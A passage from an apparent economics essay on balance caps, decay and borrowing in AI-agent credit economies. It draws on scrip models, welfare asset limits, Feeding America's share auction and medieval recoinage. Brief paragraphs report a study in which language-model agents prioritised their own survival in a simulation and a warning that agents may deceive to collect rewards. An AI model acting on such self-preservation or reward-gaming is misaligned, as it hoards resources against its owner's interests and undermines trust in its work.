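A provider could test this much as Liebman and Mahoney did, by comparing requests from the last hours before a reset with earlier ones and asking subscribers which results they used. If it also let some customers carry over unused allowance, it could repeat the Department of Justice comparison, which had only one late project, with far more late requests. The results could well differ between people and agents, because a person who is asleep or busy lets the allowance lapse, whereas an owner can tell an agent to use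 up whatever is left, and the agent will find something to do at any hour.

Providers have a good reason to let allowances lapse, because a saved allowance is a claim on future machine time and they can't store unused time to meet it. If 1,000 subscribers each saved ten weeks of allowance and used it all in the same week, the provider would need ten times its usual capacity or have to break its promise. Credits that pay for work between agents don't all create such a claim, because the operator doesn't have to supply what agents buy from one another. So an operator could let credits for its own compute lapse without expiring the credits that agents pay each other.

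The harm from a burst of low-value use also depends on its timing. At night it may cost little more than the electricity, but at a busy time it delays somebody with a better use for the machines. A provider can reduce that harm by scheduling resets for quiet hours, without changing the size of the allowance.

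## Do agents earn and save less when balances are limited?

An agent that expects to lose credits, or to spend them badly before they lapse, has less reason to earn them. If it turns down work because its account is full enough, the agents that wanted to buy from it are also worse off. The harm depends partly on why agents hold credits. A limit does little harm to an owner whose agent saves out of habit, but it can do a great deal if the agent needs its savings to keep running through a bad week.

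### Working for coupons

Scrip is artificial money that members of a group earn by providing services to one another and spend on receiving them. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) describes the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, a group of parents who paid one another in coupons worth half an hour of babysitting. At one point many couples wanted to save coupons for future evenings out, so they stayed in and looked for babysitting work. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, and soon hardly anyone could earn any. The co-op tried requiring members to go out at a certain frequency, which didn't work, and then issued more coupons. Couples with a comfortable reserve began to go out again, and work became easy to find. Eventually there were so many coupons that most couples had all they needed for the foreseeable future, and nobody wanted to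 babysit.

Kash and colleagues model this story. In each round, one randomly chosen agent needs a job done and must have one credit to pay for it. The agents able to do the job decide whether to volunteer, and one of the volunteers gets it. The buyer gains more from the job than the seller loses by doing it. In a large population of patient agents, each agent does nearly as well as possible by volunteering whenever its balance is below some threshold and refusing otherwise.

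The threshold exists because an additional credit is useful only on the day when the agent would otherwise have run out. For an agent with 2 credits, that day may come soon. For one with 50, it may be years away, and a benefit that far off is worth less today. An agent therefore keeps working as long as

cost of doing a job now ≤ value of being served × discount for the wait until the credit is needed

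The wait gets longer as the balance grows, so at some balance the condition fails and the agent stops.

When more credits are in circulation, fewer agents have nothing to spend, so more jobs get done. But beyond a critical amount, every agent feels rich enough to refuse work and trade stops, which Kash and colleagues call a monetary crash. The best supply is just below that amount, so an operator that aims for it could cause a crash if it has misjudged its agents. Halving the price of a job has the same effect as doubling the supply.

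The crash depends on fixed prices. When sellers can raise their prices, a glut of credits causes inflation instead. Software agents can change prices constantly, but they may not do so. In the town simulated by Regmi and colleagues, agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions.

### Trade under a cap

A balance cap matters only if it is below the balance at which agents would stop working anyway. A cap of 9 credits changes nothing for agents who would stop at 5, but it makes agents who would stop at 50 stop much earlier, because they would lose a tenth credit.

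Suppose the cap is K credits and it binds. Every job costs one credit, all agents are alike, needs arise at random, nobody can borrow, and agents work whenever they have room for another credit. The operator has issued an average of K/2 credits per agent.

Each job moves one credit, so balances change one step at a time. Once the market has settled, the number of agents moving from 3 credits to 4 in each period must equal the number moving from 4 to 3. When the average balance is half the cap K, an agent with room for a credit is as likely to earn one as an agent with credits is to spend one. The two numbers can therefore match only if as many agents hold 3 credits as hold 4, and the same is true of every other pair of neighbouring balances. So agents are spread evenly over the K + 1 possible balances from 0 to K, and a share 1/(K + 1) of buyers have nothing to spend.

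Kash and colleagues assume that many agents can do any given job, so a seller with a full account is easy to replace. *Designing Practicable Distributed Exchange for Online Communities* (Xu, van der Schaar and Zame, 2011) instead matches each buyer with one random seller. A trade fails if the buyer has no money or the seller's account is full, and the share of trades that go ahead is (K/(K + 1))².

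| Cap, in jobs | Buyers with no credits | Jobs done, many possible sellers | Jobs done, one possible seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| 20 | 5% | 95% | 91% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% | 98% |

Sellers earn nothing from jobs that don't happen, so agents' earnings fall in the same proportion as the number of jobs. The loss from a cap is a little smaller than the table suggests, because some agents would be broke without one. If agents would choose to stop saving at 20 credits anyway, a cap of 4 raises the share of broke buyers from 5% to 20%. Buyers that can wait until they have earned a credit also lose less than buyers whose need passes.

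The cap is measured here in jobs, but an operator would set it in credits. Where a job costs 100 credits, a cap of 2,000 covers 20 jobs, and about one buyer in twenty is broke. Where a job costs 500, the same cap covers four jobs, and one buyer in five is broke. A single cap for the whole economy therefore does the most harm in markets for expensive services.

The operator also has to match the supply of credits to the cap. With a cap of 4 and an average of 1 credit per agent, 46% of buyers have no credits, and just over half of meetings with a single seller end in a trade. If the average is 4, every account is full and nobody has a reason to work, so an operator that caps balances in a running market without withdrawing credits could bring trade to a halt. Xu and colleagues prove that trade is highest when the average balance is half the threshold at which agents stop working, provided agents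 keep to that threshold. They also show that an average of 2 credits per agent allows at most 80% of possible trades, whatever the threshold. They found an "enormous" loss from using a design whose agents stop at 3 credits instead of the best available design, except within a small range of levels of patience.

Caps look better when some agents hoard. Suppose 100 agents share 450 credits under a cap of 9, and ten of them work but never buy anything. The ten can hold at most 90 credits, so the others have an average of 4 each, and the share of them who are broke rises from 10% to about 13%. Without a cap, the ten would eventually hold every credit. Kash and colleagues would deal with hoarders by adjusting the money supply, which works in their model. But in a bounded agent economy, that would build up the large idle balances the designer wanted to prevent.

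### Decay and the decision to work

Decay affects work through the same wait, because a credit earned today will have shrunk by the time the agent needs it. This adds to any discount the agent already applies. Suppose that doing a job costs an agent's owner half of what being served is worth. At 1% a day, a credit keeps at least half its value for 69 days, so the agent has no reason to keep working once its balance will last longer than that. If the job costs 90% of what being served is worth, the agent stops when it has enough for about 10 days. At Gesell's 5.2% a year, these limits are about 13 years and 2 years. The calculation is rough because the rest of the balance shrinks too, but it suggests that decay discourages low-margin sellers first.

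Some owners would instead have their agents work more. If an owner wants its agent to always hold 2,000 credits, a decay of 1% a day takes 20 credits each day, and the agent has to do 20 credits' worth of extra work to replace them. It is hard to guess which response is more common, because it depends on whether owners treat a reserve as a fixed requirement or hold a smaller one when holding it costs more.

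Scrip in these models has no value outside the system. An agent that can sell its credits for dollars as soon as it earns them has a reason to work no matter how full its account is, but more value then leaves the operator's market.

### Reserves that keep an agent running

In the babysitting model, an agent that runs out of credits misses an evening out. An agent that pays for its own inference loses more when it runs out, because it can no longer work to earn more. *ClawCoin* describes a treasury that pays operating costs every day but may not receive revenue.

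An agent that pays 400 credits for inference every morning and has an even chance of earning 1,000 credits during the day gains 100 credits a day on average. If it starts with 2,000 credits and has no limit on its balance, it has about a 21% chance of ever being unable to pay for a day's inference. If it survives the first few bad runs, it builds up a balance that protects it from later ones.

With a cap of 2,000 credits, the same agent is certain to run out eventually, and lasts 38 days on average. It has the same bad runs as before but can no longer save beyond the cap in good ones. With a cap of 4,000 it lasts about 269 days, seven times as long. Decay at 1% a day harms this agent less, because its balance can still move towards an average of roughly 10,000 credits, or 25 days of costs.

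The owner can restart a stranded agent by sending it money, but the agent may have stopped in the middle of a job whose result its customer needed for another job. *ClawCoin* reports simulations of chains of delegated work in which agents paid in a dollar stablecoin and the price of compute could jump partway through. In these simulations, 3.2% of single-step jobs failed, compared with 17.6% of jobs that passed through eight agents. Empty accounts did not cause those failures, but an agent that runs out of credits breaks the chain in the same way. A cap meant to contain trouble could therefore make failures spread more easily between agents.

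*ClawCoin* also describes a market of eight language-model agents that ran for 500 rounds. An agent had to leave when its treasury could no longer cover its expected costs for the next three rounds. Four agents survived when they traded in the dollar stablecoin, and six survived when they traded in ClawCoin, whose value follows the price of compute. With so few agents, a difference of two is weak evidence that ClawCoin helped them survive. The experiment did not limit balances, but under its exit rule, a cap below three rounds of expected costs would have forced every agent out at once.

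In a separate simulation, shocks to the price of compute cut the amount of work a fixed dollar treasury could pay for by up to 24.7%. A cap fixed in credits would likewise cover less work when compute became more expensive, which is when agents would need larger reserves. An operator could avoid this by defining the cap in days of typical operating costs.

### Savings limits in American welfare

Many poor Americans have lived under something like a balance cap, because some welfare programmes turn away households whose savings exceed a set amount. *Precautionary Saving and Social Insurance* (Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes, 1994) shows in theory that such limits discourage saving by households that expect to earn little over their lives. In the paper's numerical model, rich and poor households have the same preferences, but poor households are still much more likely to hold almost no wealth,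 as they are in reality. People who save nothing may therefore be responding sensibly to the rules.

That result combines two effects, which Gruber and Yelowitz (1999) set out separately. The programmes provide a safety net, so people have less need to save for emergencies, and the test penalises people who have savings. A balance cap produces only the second effect, and in a milder form, unless the operator also rescues agents that go broke. If a programme pays $400 a month to families with less than $1,000 in savings, a family that saves one dollar too many loses $400 a month. An agent that earns one credit over its cap loses only that credit.

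The 1996 welfare reform brought looser savings limits and other new incentives to save. Theory predicted that single mothers, the group most likely to need welfare, would save more. In *Do Welfare Asset Limits Affect Household Saving?*, Hurst and Ziliak (2004) followed single-mother families from 1994 to 2001 and found no effect on their saving, either in absolute terms or compared with male household heads and women without children.

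Other researchers did find effects. *Does Means-Testing Welfare Discourage Saving?* compared states in 1978 and estimated that households headed by women had about 50 cents more wealth for each extra dollar in the limit. *Welfare Reform and Household Saving* (Hurst and Ziliak, 2001), an earlier version of the reform study, reported a modest rise in easily spent savings among the families most likely to need welfare, but no effect on broader measures. Easily spent savings fell in states that stopped counting the value of a family's car, perhaps because families used money from the bank to buy a better one.

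Nam concluded that higher limits may well have encouraged saving, and that welfare recipients were more likely to build up financial assets in states that had raised their limits earlier. Nam used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, as Hurst and Ziliak (2006) did in the published version of their study, so the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured and compared the policies. For food stamps, *SNAP Participation, Asset Limits, and Financial Security* found that looser rules made people three percentage points more likely to live in a household with a bank account. The looser rules changed the behaviour of families with wealth well below the federal limit, so a limit can influence people who never reach it.

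This evidence suggests an effect between nothing and half of what the limit allows, mostly on money that people can spend easily. It offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to cap agents' balances. Welfare families have little left over to save, so a limit may rarely stop them from saving more, whereas an agent with a steady surplus reaches a low cap within days. Some families may also not know the rules, while an agent can read the operator's terms before every job.

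### What language models do with spare money

The closest thing to a direct test is the windfall in Regmi and colleagues' town, where agents kept nearly all of the money they received. Afterward, those who had received 5,000 rupees spent an average of 2,096, and the others spent 1,896, a difference small enough to be chance. Agents like these would quickly reach a cap, and they would lose a lot of money to decay.

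All nine windfall runs used one model, Qwen3.8-27B, so the reluctance to spend may be specific to that model. When the researchers replaced it with gpt-oss-20b in other runs, without windfalls, median wealth was 23% lower and 62% more agents moved between wealth groups.

Memory seems not to have affected how much wealth the agents held. When Regmi and colleagues removed the agents' tools for writing and searching memories, median wealth fell by about 4%, a difference that could be due to chance, though they compared only six pairs of runs. If the agents had been saving towards a goal, losing their notes about it should have changed how much they held. The result fits better with agents that didn't get round to spending.

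The agents' earnings hardly responded to conditions either. When tourists arrived at twelve times the rate, business revenue was 4.6 times as high, but total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could again be due to chance. Business owners could have raised wages but almost never did. A model that assumes agents carefully adjust their work to small changes in the value of a credit may therefore overestimate their response, at least for agents of this kind.

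*AI Financial Advice* (2026) compared a language model's advice on personal finances with a standard life-cycle model, in which people save while they earn and draw on their savings later. The language model advised saving so much and withdrawing so slowly that only an unrealistic degree of patience could explain it. The advice also dealt poorly with bad luck. A household in the life-cycle model draws on its reserves to keep spending almost as much after losing a job, but the spending that the language model recommended rose and fell closely with income.

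An agent that ran its own account on this pattern would build up a large balance, then cut back in a bad week instead of drawing on it. Such a reserve gives little protection, so the owner would lose less from a cap than the example of the agent with uncertain revenue implies. The advice study doesn't address whether language models handle their own accounts the way they advise people to handle theirs.

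### Whose motive is it?

Kash and colleagues call an agent "standard" if it dislikes doing the work and wants credits only for what they buy. When the agent is software, its owner bears the cost of the work and gets the benefit of the purchases. If the agent faithfully carries out its owner's wishes, it saves for the owner's reasons, and the theory of thresholds describes what a sensible owner would tell it to do. An owner who dislikes losing credits to decay can lower the agent's target balance and keep a reserve in dollars instead.

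Training may have given models tendencies that affect how much they save. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put agents in a simulated world modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents must gather resources to stay alive. Nobody told the agents to survive, but with every model tested, they behaved as if survival mattered to them. Some put their own preservation first, some gave up resources for the group, and others concentrated on reproducing. The researchers suggest that the models picked up these habits from human writing. If an agent treats credits as something it needs to stay alive, it might hold more of them than its owner has use for. This is a guess, because the study measured how agents treated energy, and they may not treat a bank balance the same way.

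People sometimes accumulate useless credits too. Kash and colleagues mention that some volunteers for SETI@home, a project that used people's computers to search for alien signals, sent in fake results to climb its ranking of contributors. An owner could accidentally cause the same behaviour by telling an agent to maximise its balance. The agent would stop working when it reached a cap, but under decay it would never stop, because its balance would always be shrinking, and the owner would pay for the computing.

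An experiment could test whether agents hold money out of habit or to serve their owners' purposes. Researchers could run the same simulated market with and without decay, and tell only half of the agents how large a reserve their owners want and why. Agents that hold the same balance in both markets are not weighing the cost of holding money. If only the agents with clear instructions adjust their balances, the owners' wishes are causing the change, and economic theory is a fair guide to agents whose owners spell out what the money is for. Regmi and colleagues have released their data but not their simulation platform, so another team would have to build its own.

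## Can borrowing and pooled funding replace agents' own savings?

An agent that needs an 8,000-credit dataset doesn't have to own 8,000 credits. Its owner could pay, another agent could lend it the money, several agents could buy the dataset together, or a public body could fund the work. If one of these usually works, balance limits stop few projects and matter only to agents that can't get outside funding.

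The table uses an agent that earns 100 credits a day while balances decay by 1% a day. It leaves out interest and fees.

| Source of the money | Who holds it before the purchase | Day of purchase | Credits the agent must earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own savings | The agent | 161 | 16,100 |
| Project account without decay | Whoever runs the account | 80 | 8,000 |
| Four agents sharing the price | Each of the four | 23 | 2,300 each |
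| Loan | The lender | 1 | 8,000, after the purchase |
| Advance from the owner | The owner | 1 | Whatever the owner asks |

### Permission instead of money

The PYMNTS article *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues against agents having savings at all: "AI agents may not need money; they need permission to spend it." In this arrangement, a company's treasury keeps the cash in one place and authorizes its software to make approved purchases. Cards, stablecoins and bank transfers are then just different ways to pay. The important part is the set of rules that determines, at the moment of payment, which agent pays whom, how much and for what.

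Help Net Security's *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls* describes a product of this kind that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has designed. The owner puts money into an Account Wallet, creates a Virtual Wallet for each agent, and sets spending caps, transaction limits and a list of approved merchants. The agent can pay without asking within those limits. If it reaches its limit, it can request more, and somebody decides whether to approve the request. An employer might use this to give each employee's agent a weekly budget.

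In a bounded agent economy, the owner could keep dollars outside and buy 8,000 credits on the day the agent needs them. The owner would then bear the whole risk of a bad purchase. The dollars could even come from the agent's own earnings. If the owner sells each day's 100 credits at the operator's exchange window for a 1% fee, and pays the same fee to buy credits back, the owner can afford the dataset after 82 days, compared with 161 if the agent saves in credits. But the owner has still saved the full price, in dollars that the limits don't apply to.

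Permission doesn't help when the owner has no money or isn't there to ask. A student whose agent runs on its own earnings can't advance it 8,000 credits. Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to operate independently of any individual and to outnumber personal assistants, and it isn't obvious who would top up their accounts. Approval also takes time. If a firm has 1,000 agents that each make one request a week, and a person needs five minutes to check each request, the checks occupy two full-time employees. Approving requests automatically would only raise the limit.

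The permission argument fits companies best, since they have a treasury to draw on. It also means that balance limits barely constrain agents with rich owners, but fully constrain agents that must live on their own earnings.

### When own savings are enough

Like McKinnon's farmer, many good businesses in poor countries can grow only out of their own profits. Moll (2014), in *Productivity Losses from Financial Frictions*, modelled businesses whose productivity varies from one to another and over time. Each can use machines worth at most λ times its own wealth, so with λ = 1 nobody can borrow. Moll puts λ at 1.2 for India and 4.15 for the United States, based on how much outside finance businesses use in each country.

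In the model, the wealth of a business grows each year by

λ × (return on machines − interest − wear) + interest − impatience

The term in brackets is zero for a business that isn't productive enough to operate. Suppose the interest rate is 2% and impatience is 5%. With India's λ, a business that earns 10% more on its machines than they cost grows by 9% a year. An idle business, which rents its machines to others, shrinks by 3% a year. Wealth therefore gradually shifts to the businesses that use it best, which undoes some of the harm from missing credit.

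The longer a good business stays good, the more its own savings can make up for a lack of credit. If productivity never changed, the best business would end up with all the wealth, and the lack of credit would do no lasting harm. If productivity changed at random, today's best businesses would have been ordinary when they were saving, so they would have saved too little. Moll takes the realistic range for the correlation between one year's productivity and the next to be 0.75 to 0.97, which means that a business 10% above average this year is roughly 7.5 to 9.7% above it next year. In that range, businesses' own savings undo part of the damage, but slowly. After a reform, the economy's productivity takes four to seven years to get halfway to its new level, and the stock of capital takes 15 to 25 years.

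Midrigan and Xu are more optimistic about self-financing. In their model, fit to data on individual plants, misallocated capital lowers productivity by at most 5 to 7% even when plants have no outside finance, because efficient plants quickly save enough to stop needing it.

These results give an operator reason not to worry about credit only if agents can save. Midrigan and Xu's efficient plants escape the shortage by accumulating funds, and a cap of 2,000 credits stops an agent from doing that. In Moll's model, the economy recovers by concentrating wealth in the most productive hands, which is what the limits are meant to prevent. VoxChina's *When Do Financial Frictions Matter for Misallocation?* reports that better access to finance can bring large gains among Chinese firms where something else also distorts how they use capital. Balance limits weren't among the distortions in that research,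 but they could have the same effect.

The businesses in Moll's model hold their wealth as machines, so a charge on money wouldn't reduce it. Some agents might be able to do the same. An agent that can buy a robot, or a share in one, can grow in the same way under any balance limit. Ownership of the robots would then become concentrated instead.

Large purchases weaken self-financing further. Moll assumes that businesses can add capital in any amount, and warns that the losses he calculates are a lower bound if they can't. A business whose savings are far below the price of a big machine may decide not to save for it, however good the return. Ups and downs in productivity can help, because a lucky run may earn the business enough to buy the machine, but an agent at its cap can't keep those extra earnings.

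The comparison with human businesses is weakest on timing. An agent's edge may come from the model it runs on and disappear when a rival moves to a newer one. If the edge halves every six months, its correlation from one year to the next is only 0.25, well below Moll's realistic range. Agents may also earn back the price of their equipment much faster than a factory does, so the important comparison is between how long the edge lasts and how long the agent needs to save. With an edge that halves every six months, the agent in the table loses 46% of it while saving 8,000 credits if its balance decays, and about a quarter if it doesn't.

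### Borrowing when balances are small

A loan lets an agent buy before it has saved the full price. An agent that borrows 8,000 credits without interest can buy the dataset on the first day and repay 100 a day for 80 days, so its earnings never sit in the account long enough to shrink. The lender bears the risk that the agent earns less than expected or disappears.

One possible reason for Moll's limit on borrowing would apply to agents too. Suppose a borrower could steal a fraction 1/λ of the machines it rents but would lose its own wealth if it did. It gains nothing by stealing if the stolen machines are worth no more than that wealth, so a lender will supply machines worth up to λ times the borrower's wealth. An agent with 2,000 credits at stake could rent machines worth 8,300 credits at the American λ and 2,400 at the Indian one. A cap of 2,000 credits limits borrowing as well as saving,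 because no agent can put up more than that from its account. Decay has a similar effect because the security shrinks during the loan.

An agent could pledge a machine as collateral instead of credits, or its owner could guarantee the loan. The guarantee helps only agents whose owners have money, and those agents could have asked their owners for an advance instead.

Caps also restrict lenders. If no account can hold more than 2,000 credits, an 8,000-credit loan needs at least four lenders. A lender loses any repayments that arrive after its account is full again. Only the operator avoids these problems, because it issues the credits.

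### A share auction whose members can borrow

Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks in the United States, has run a bounded economy with loans from the issuer since 2005. Prendergast, an economist who helped design it, describes how it works in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

Before 2005, Feeding America offered each truckload to the food bank at the top of a queue, which was ordered by how much food each had received relative to the poverty in its area. The food bank had four to six hours to answer, and a refusal counted against it as if it had taken the load. The charity treated every pound of food as equal and knew little about what the food banks already had. Committee members often cited the Idaho Food Bank, which was offered potatoes when it had a warehouse full of them.

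Now each food bank receives a currency called shares, in proportion to need, and bids for truckloads in two sealed-bid auctions a day. Food banks can't spend shares outside the auction. Shares don't decay or earn interest, and every night Feeding America redistributes the ones spent that day. The auction still ran twice a day when Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) covered it.

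The shares have a loose balance limit. A food bank that has saved 200,000 shares gets no more, because it doesn't seem to need them. From 2005 to 2011 a share bought three to four pounds of food on average, and a truckload weighs 25,000 to 30,000 pounds, so 200,000 shares would buy 20 to 32 truckloads at average prices. In the most expensive tenth of auctions, a share bought two pounds or less. At two pounds, 200,000 shares would still buy 13 to 16 truckloads. The limit therefore affects food banks that have stopped spending, but not those saving for a large purchase. An operator could similarly set its cap at a multiple of the largest purchase that agents commonly make.

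The designers added credit because they feared that small food banks would never have enough shares for the most popular loads. Food banks with below-median need, which tend to be small, can borrow enough to bring their balance up to the estimated price of a highly desired load. The loans are interest-free, but at least half of the shares a borrower receives each night go towards the debt. A food bank that gets 1,000 shares a night and borrows 8,000 repays the loan within 16 nights.

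Food banks were slow to start using credit. It played a part in 4% of winning bids in the first 18 months and about 11% from 2008 to 2011, or almost a quarter of the wins by food banks eligible for credit. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016, working paper) reports that they used it mainly for expensive goods. Some food banks kept low balances and borrowed often, while others built up large stocks of shares they never spent.

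Food banks with plenty of food from other sources spent a smaller part of their shares, which lowered prices and let those with little buy more. Food banks that mostly bought cheaper food received 66% more of it, and 10% more of the expensive kind, than under the queue. The unspent shares, which Gesell would have called hoarded money, did no visible harm here, though suddenly spending them all would have pushed prices up.

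*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the new allocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and that food banks saved another $16 million a year by getting food from closer by. Small food banks received 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds, and the timing suggests that the auction caused at least some of the rise. The working paper reports an increase of 50 million pounds in the first seven months alone, on a base of about 140 million. These figures compare the whole package with the queue, so they don't isolate the effect of credit.

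The loans are also safer than loans between agents would be. Feeding America controls the borrower's income and can collect repayment before the borrower receives it. A food bank also can't close its account and open another under a new name. Prendergast gives two main reasons why the currency works. More than a million pounds of food arrives every day, so a food bank that doesn't like today's loads won't wait long for better ones, and food banks expect to be bidding for many years. An agent, by contrast, may exist for only an afternoon. An operator lending on these terms could take half of every payment an agent receives, because it runs the ledger. But it would need to know who owns the agent, and the agent could avoid the deduction by asking its customers to pay in dollars.

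### Paying in stages, and escrow

Payment in instalments needs no outside lender because the seller extends the credit. Suppose an agent wants to buy 8,000 credits' worth of data. If the collector delivers a batch a day and receives 100 credits for each, the buyer never needs a large balance, and neither side can lose more than one batch. But if the collector has to spend 6,000 credits on sensors before it has any data, it must find that money itself, which it can't do under a cap of 2,000. The buyer could pay the 6,000 first, but then it would need a balance that large and would bear the risk that nothing arrives.

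Instalments therefore suit work whose costs and results both come gradually, which leaves out most laboratory experiments and exclusive licences.

Escrow lets a buyer and seller trade even if they distrust each other, because a third party holds the price and releases it when the seller has delivered. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agent economies could check results automatically and enforce outcomes with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement without further action by either side. Escrow protects the buyer against non-delivery and the seller against non-payment, but somebody must still deposit the full 8,000 credits. If escrowed credits decay by 1% a day, a deposit of 8,000 shrinks to about 5,900 over a 30-day job, so the buyer would have to deposit about 10,800 for the seller to receive the agreed price.

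The remaining risk is in the test that releases the money. A program can confirm that a file has arrived or that a machine ran for 16 days, but it can't easily tell whether a research report is any good. Tomašev and colleagues warn that advanced agents may use deception to collect a reward without doing what the reward was for. A seller paid for 10,000 rows of data, for example, has an incentive to make some up, and if the test misses the fake rows, whoever relied on it bears the loss.

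### Buying together

Feeding America's food banks can also bid jointly and split a truckload. Prendergast gives an example in Chicago Booth Magazine's *How Do You Help Food Banks Get Exactly the Food They Need?*, in which food banks in Idaho, Montana and North Dakota each bid for a third of a truckload of yogurt. Joint bids made up only 1.2 to 2% of winning bids from 2005 to 2011, with three bidders on average. But the five food banks that used them most won half of their loads that way, so pooling seems to matter mainly to a few members.

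Pooling reduces what agents lose to decay, because four small balances lose much less than one large balance that takes months to build. It also lets agents buy things that cost more than one agent's savings ceiling. Six agents that each earn 100 credits a day can buy a 12,000-credit dataset after 23 days. Each contributor holds its own share until the purchase and risks losing it if the dataset is bad or the organiser is dishonest.

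Whether agents will pool depends on what they are buying. A truckload of yogurt can be divided so that each food bank gets only the part it paid for. A dataset is easy to copy, so owners can share it easily but may be tempted to let others pay for it. Suppose the 8,000-credit dataset is worth 3,000 credits to each of four owners. If all four pay 2,000, each gains 1,000. An owner who doesn't pay and gets a copy later gains 3,000. But the other three would then have to pay 2,667 each, which a cap of 2,000 doesn't allow, so nobody gets the dataset. A contract that collects no money until all four have pledged solves this, provided the buyers can keep outsiders from getting a copy.

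Pooling can't fund a project that is useful to only one owner, such as an exclusive licence or a study of that owner's customers. It also doesn't suit a project whose benefits are spread so widely that most of those who gain would never join the pool.

### Missions

Tomašev and colleagues describe "mission economies" for projects of that last kind. These are agent markets that one or more public bodies would direct towards an agreed goal, such as preventing pandemics or reducing plastic pollution. The idea builds on the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on how governments can shape markets around large goals. The sponsor would hold the money, and the currency would be tied to the goal because agents would earn it by contributing. Tomašev and colleagues think agents may be easier to coordinate than people, whose motives are more complicated.

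Missions among humans have yet to produce results in many of the areas where people have proposed them. Kirchherr and colleagues raise five criticisms. The people who set missions may choose goals without enough scrutiny, put too much faith in top-down government, involve too narrow a set of participants, pick winners in advance, and cause harm they didn't foresee. A mission to protect the environment, for instance, might hold back growth in poorer countries.

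Tomašev and colleagues want missions to stay focused on outcomes and avoid favouring established institutions and industries. Limited balances make this harder. A sponsor that pays in advance bears the risk of failure and has to choose whom to fund. Paying only for results avoids that choice, but each agent must then cover its own costs until the result is in. An agent with a balance cap of 2,000 credits couldn't run a screening study that costs 8,000 before the sponsor pays anything, unless it had a rich owner. Agents with rich owners would therefore have an advantage, even though the sponsor no longer chose whom to fund. Payments at intermediate stages would help, though the sponsor would then have to decide which stages count as progress.

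A mission also doesn't help fund projects that no public body has chosen, and these include most of what agents would want to buy for their owners.

### Accounts tied to one project

Most of these arrangements need a large sum to stay in an escrow account, a pool or a mission fund for a while. An operator could exempt such accounts from its limits. But if any agent may open one and spend the contents on anything, agents will keep all their savings there and the limits will have no effect.

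A project account would be narrower. It would hold credits for one purchase, up to its price, and could only pay the named seller or refund the contributors. Cloudflare's lists of approved merchants similarly restrict an agent's spending, but there the money belongs to the owner. In a project account, the agent's own earnings could build up without decay, and the contributors would bear the risk that the project fails.

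The effect on total balances depends on how many agents use such accounts. With a cap of 2,000, 1,000 agents can hold at most 2 million credits. If 100 of them are also saving for 8,000-credit projects, and their accounts are on average half full, that adds 400,000 credits, or a fifth. If all 1,000 are saving this way, that adds 4 million and triples the total to 6 million, still far below the 36.5 million the same agents would hold after a year of saving everything without limits.

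The restrictions on spending matter more for safety than the total does. If credits can go only to a named seller, agents can't sell them at the exchange window in a panic, and a manipulated agent can't spend them on something else. The operator can also see what each large sum is for.

Owners would look for ways around the restrictions, such as refunds. An agent could declare a project, save 8,000 credits over 80 days, then cancel and take the money back, avoiding decay. The operator could apply the missed decay to every refund. At 1% a day, the agent would then get back about 5,500 credits, the same as if it had saved in an ordinary account. But an honest agent would face the same deduction if its supplier went out of business.

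Two owners could also cheat by agreeing that one will pose as the seller, receive the 8,000 credits and hand them back. If the seller's account is under the same cap, it can keep only 2,000 of them, and the trick mostly fails. But genuine sellers need some way round the cap, so the operator has to tell them from fake ones. Where the work allows it, paying the seller as its costs arise would leave less to divert.

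Some good projects don't suit accounts restricted to a stated purpose. A research agent often can't name its next purchase until it has seen the last result, so it would have to open a new account for every step or describe its purpose so loosely that the restriction has no effect.

Naming an account's purpose also doesn't make the purpose safe. A group of agents that wants to buy up compute could open project accounts and truthfully state what they are for. The operator would have to judge the request, perhaps by adding up the accounts saving for the same resource and refusing new ones once their total reaches a set amount. That would limit how much of a resource a group may control, and it would work just as well if agents' balances had no limit.

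## How readily does value move out when limits bind?

An agent that can neither borrow nor pool can still pay for a large project by saving where the limits don't apply. The leaving condition gives the balance above which this is worthwhile, but not how many owners would do it or how soon. Governments have created similar conditions several times by making one kind of money costly to hold while people could still keep value in other forms. The effect of the charge is hard to isolate in the records because people also leave for more convenient alternatives, which often arrived at the same time as the charge.

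### Coins with an end date

For almost two centuries, rulers in large parts of medieval Europe taxed money by cancelling it. Each issue of coins had its own design and stopped being legal money on a date known in advance, when holders had to exchange their coins for fewer new ones (Svensson and Westermark, 2018, *Renovatio Monetae*). German mints usually gave three new coins for four old ones, a fee of 25%. Danish mints gave two for three. The Teutonic Order, the religious knights who ruled Prussia, took one coin in seven, and only every ten years. For an agent, the equivalent would be credits that expire unless the owner pays to renew them.

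Old coins contained about as much silver as new ones, so households could keep them and spend them where nobody checked. Rulers punished people who spent invalid coins, demanded rents, fees and fines in current ones, and penalised officials who accepted anything else. But owning old coins was mostly legal, and German city laws barred mint masters from searching homes for them. The ban on spending old coins often applied only inside the city. An Erfurt document from around 1250 required current local coins inside the town and allowed old and foreign ones outside it.

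Svensson and Westermark's model turns the choice into one comparison. Households hand in their coins if

1 − fee > (chance that an old coin escapes seizure in one period)^(periods until the next recoinage)

The left side is the share of its coins that a household keeps if it pays the fee. The right side is the share it can expect to have left at the next recoinage if it keeps spending old coins and the ruler's agents seize those they find. With a 25% fee every year and a 2% chance of seizure each month, a household keeps 75 coins out of 100 by paying and can expect to keep 78 by evading. If the chance of seizure rises to 3%, it can expect to keep only 69 by evading, so paying is better. Recoinage therefore works if the fee is low enough, the interval long enough and the chance of punishment high enough.

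The last two columns of the table follow from the fees and intervals, if a household spends each old coin about once a month.

| Place | Fee | Interval | Lost per year | Monthly chance of seizure needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1237–1364 | 1 in 7 | 10 years | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| England, 973–1035 | perhaps 1 in 4 | 6 years | 4.7% | 0.4% |
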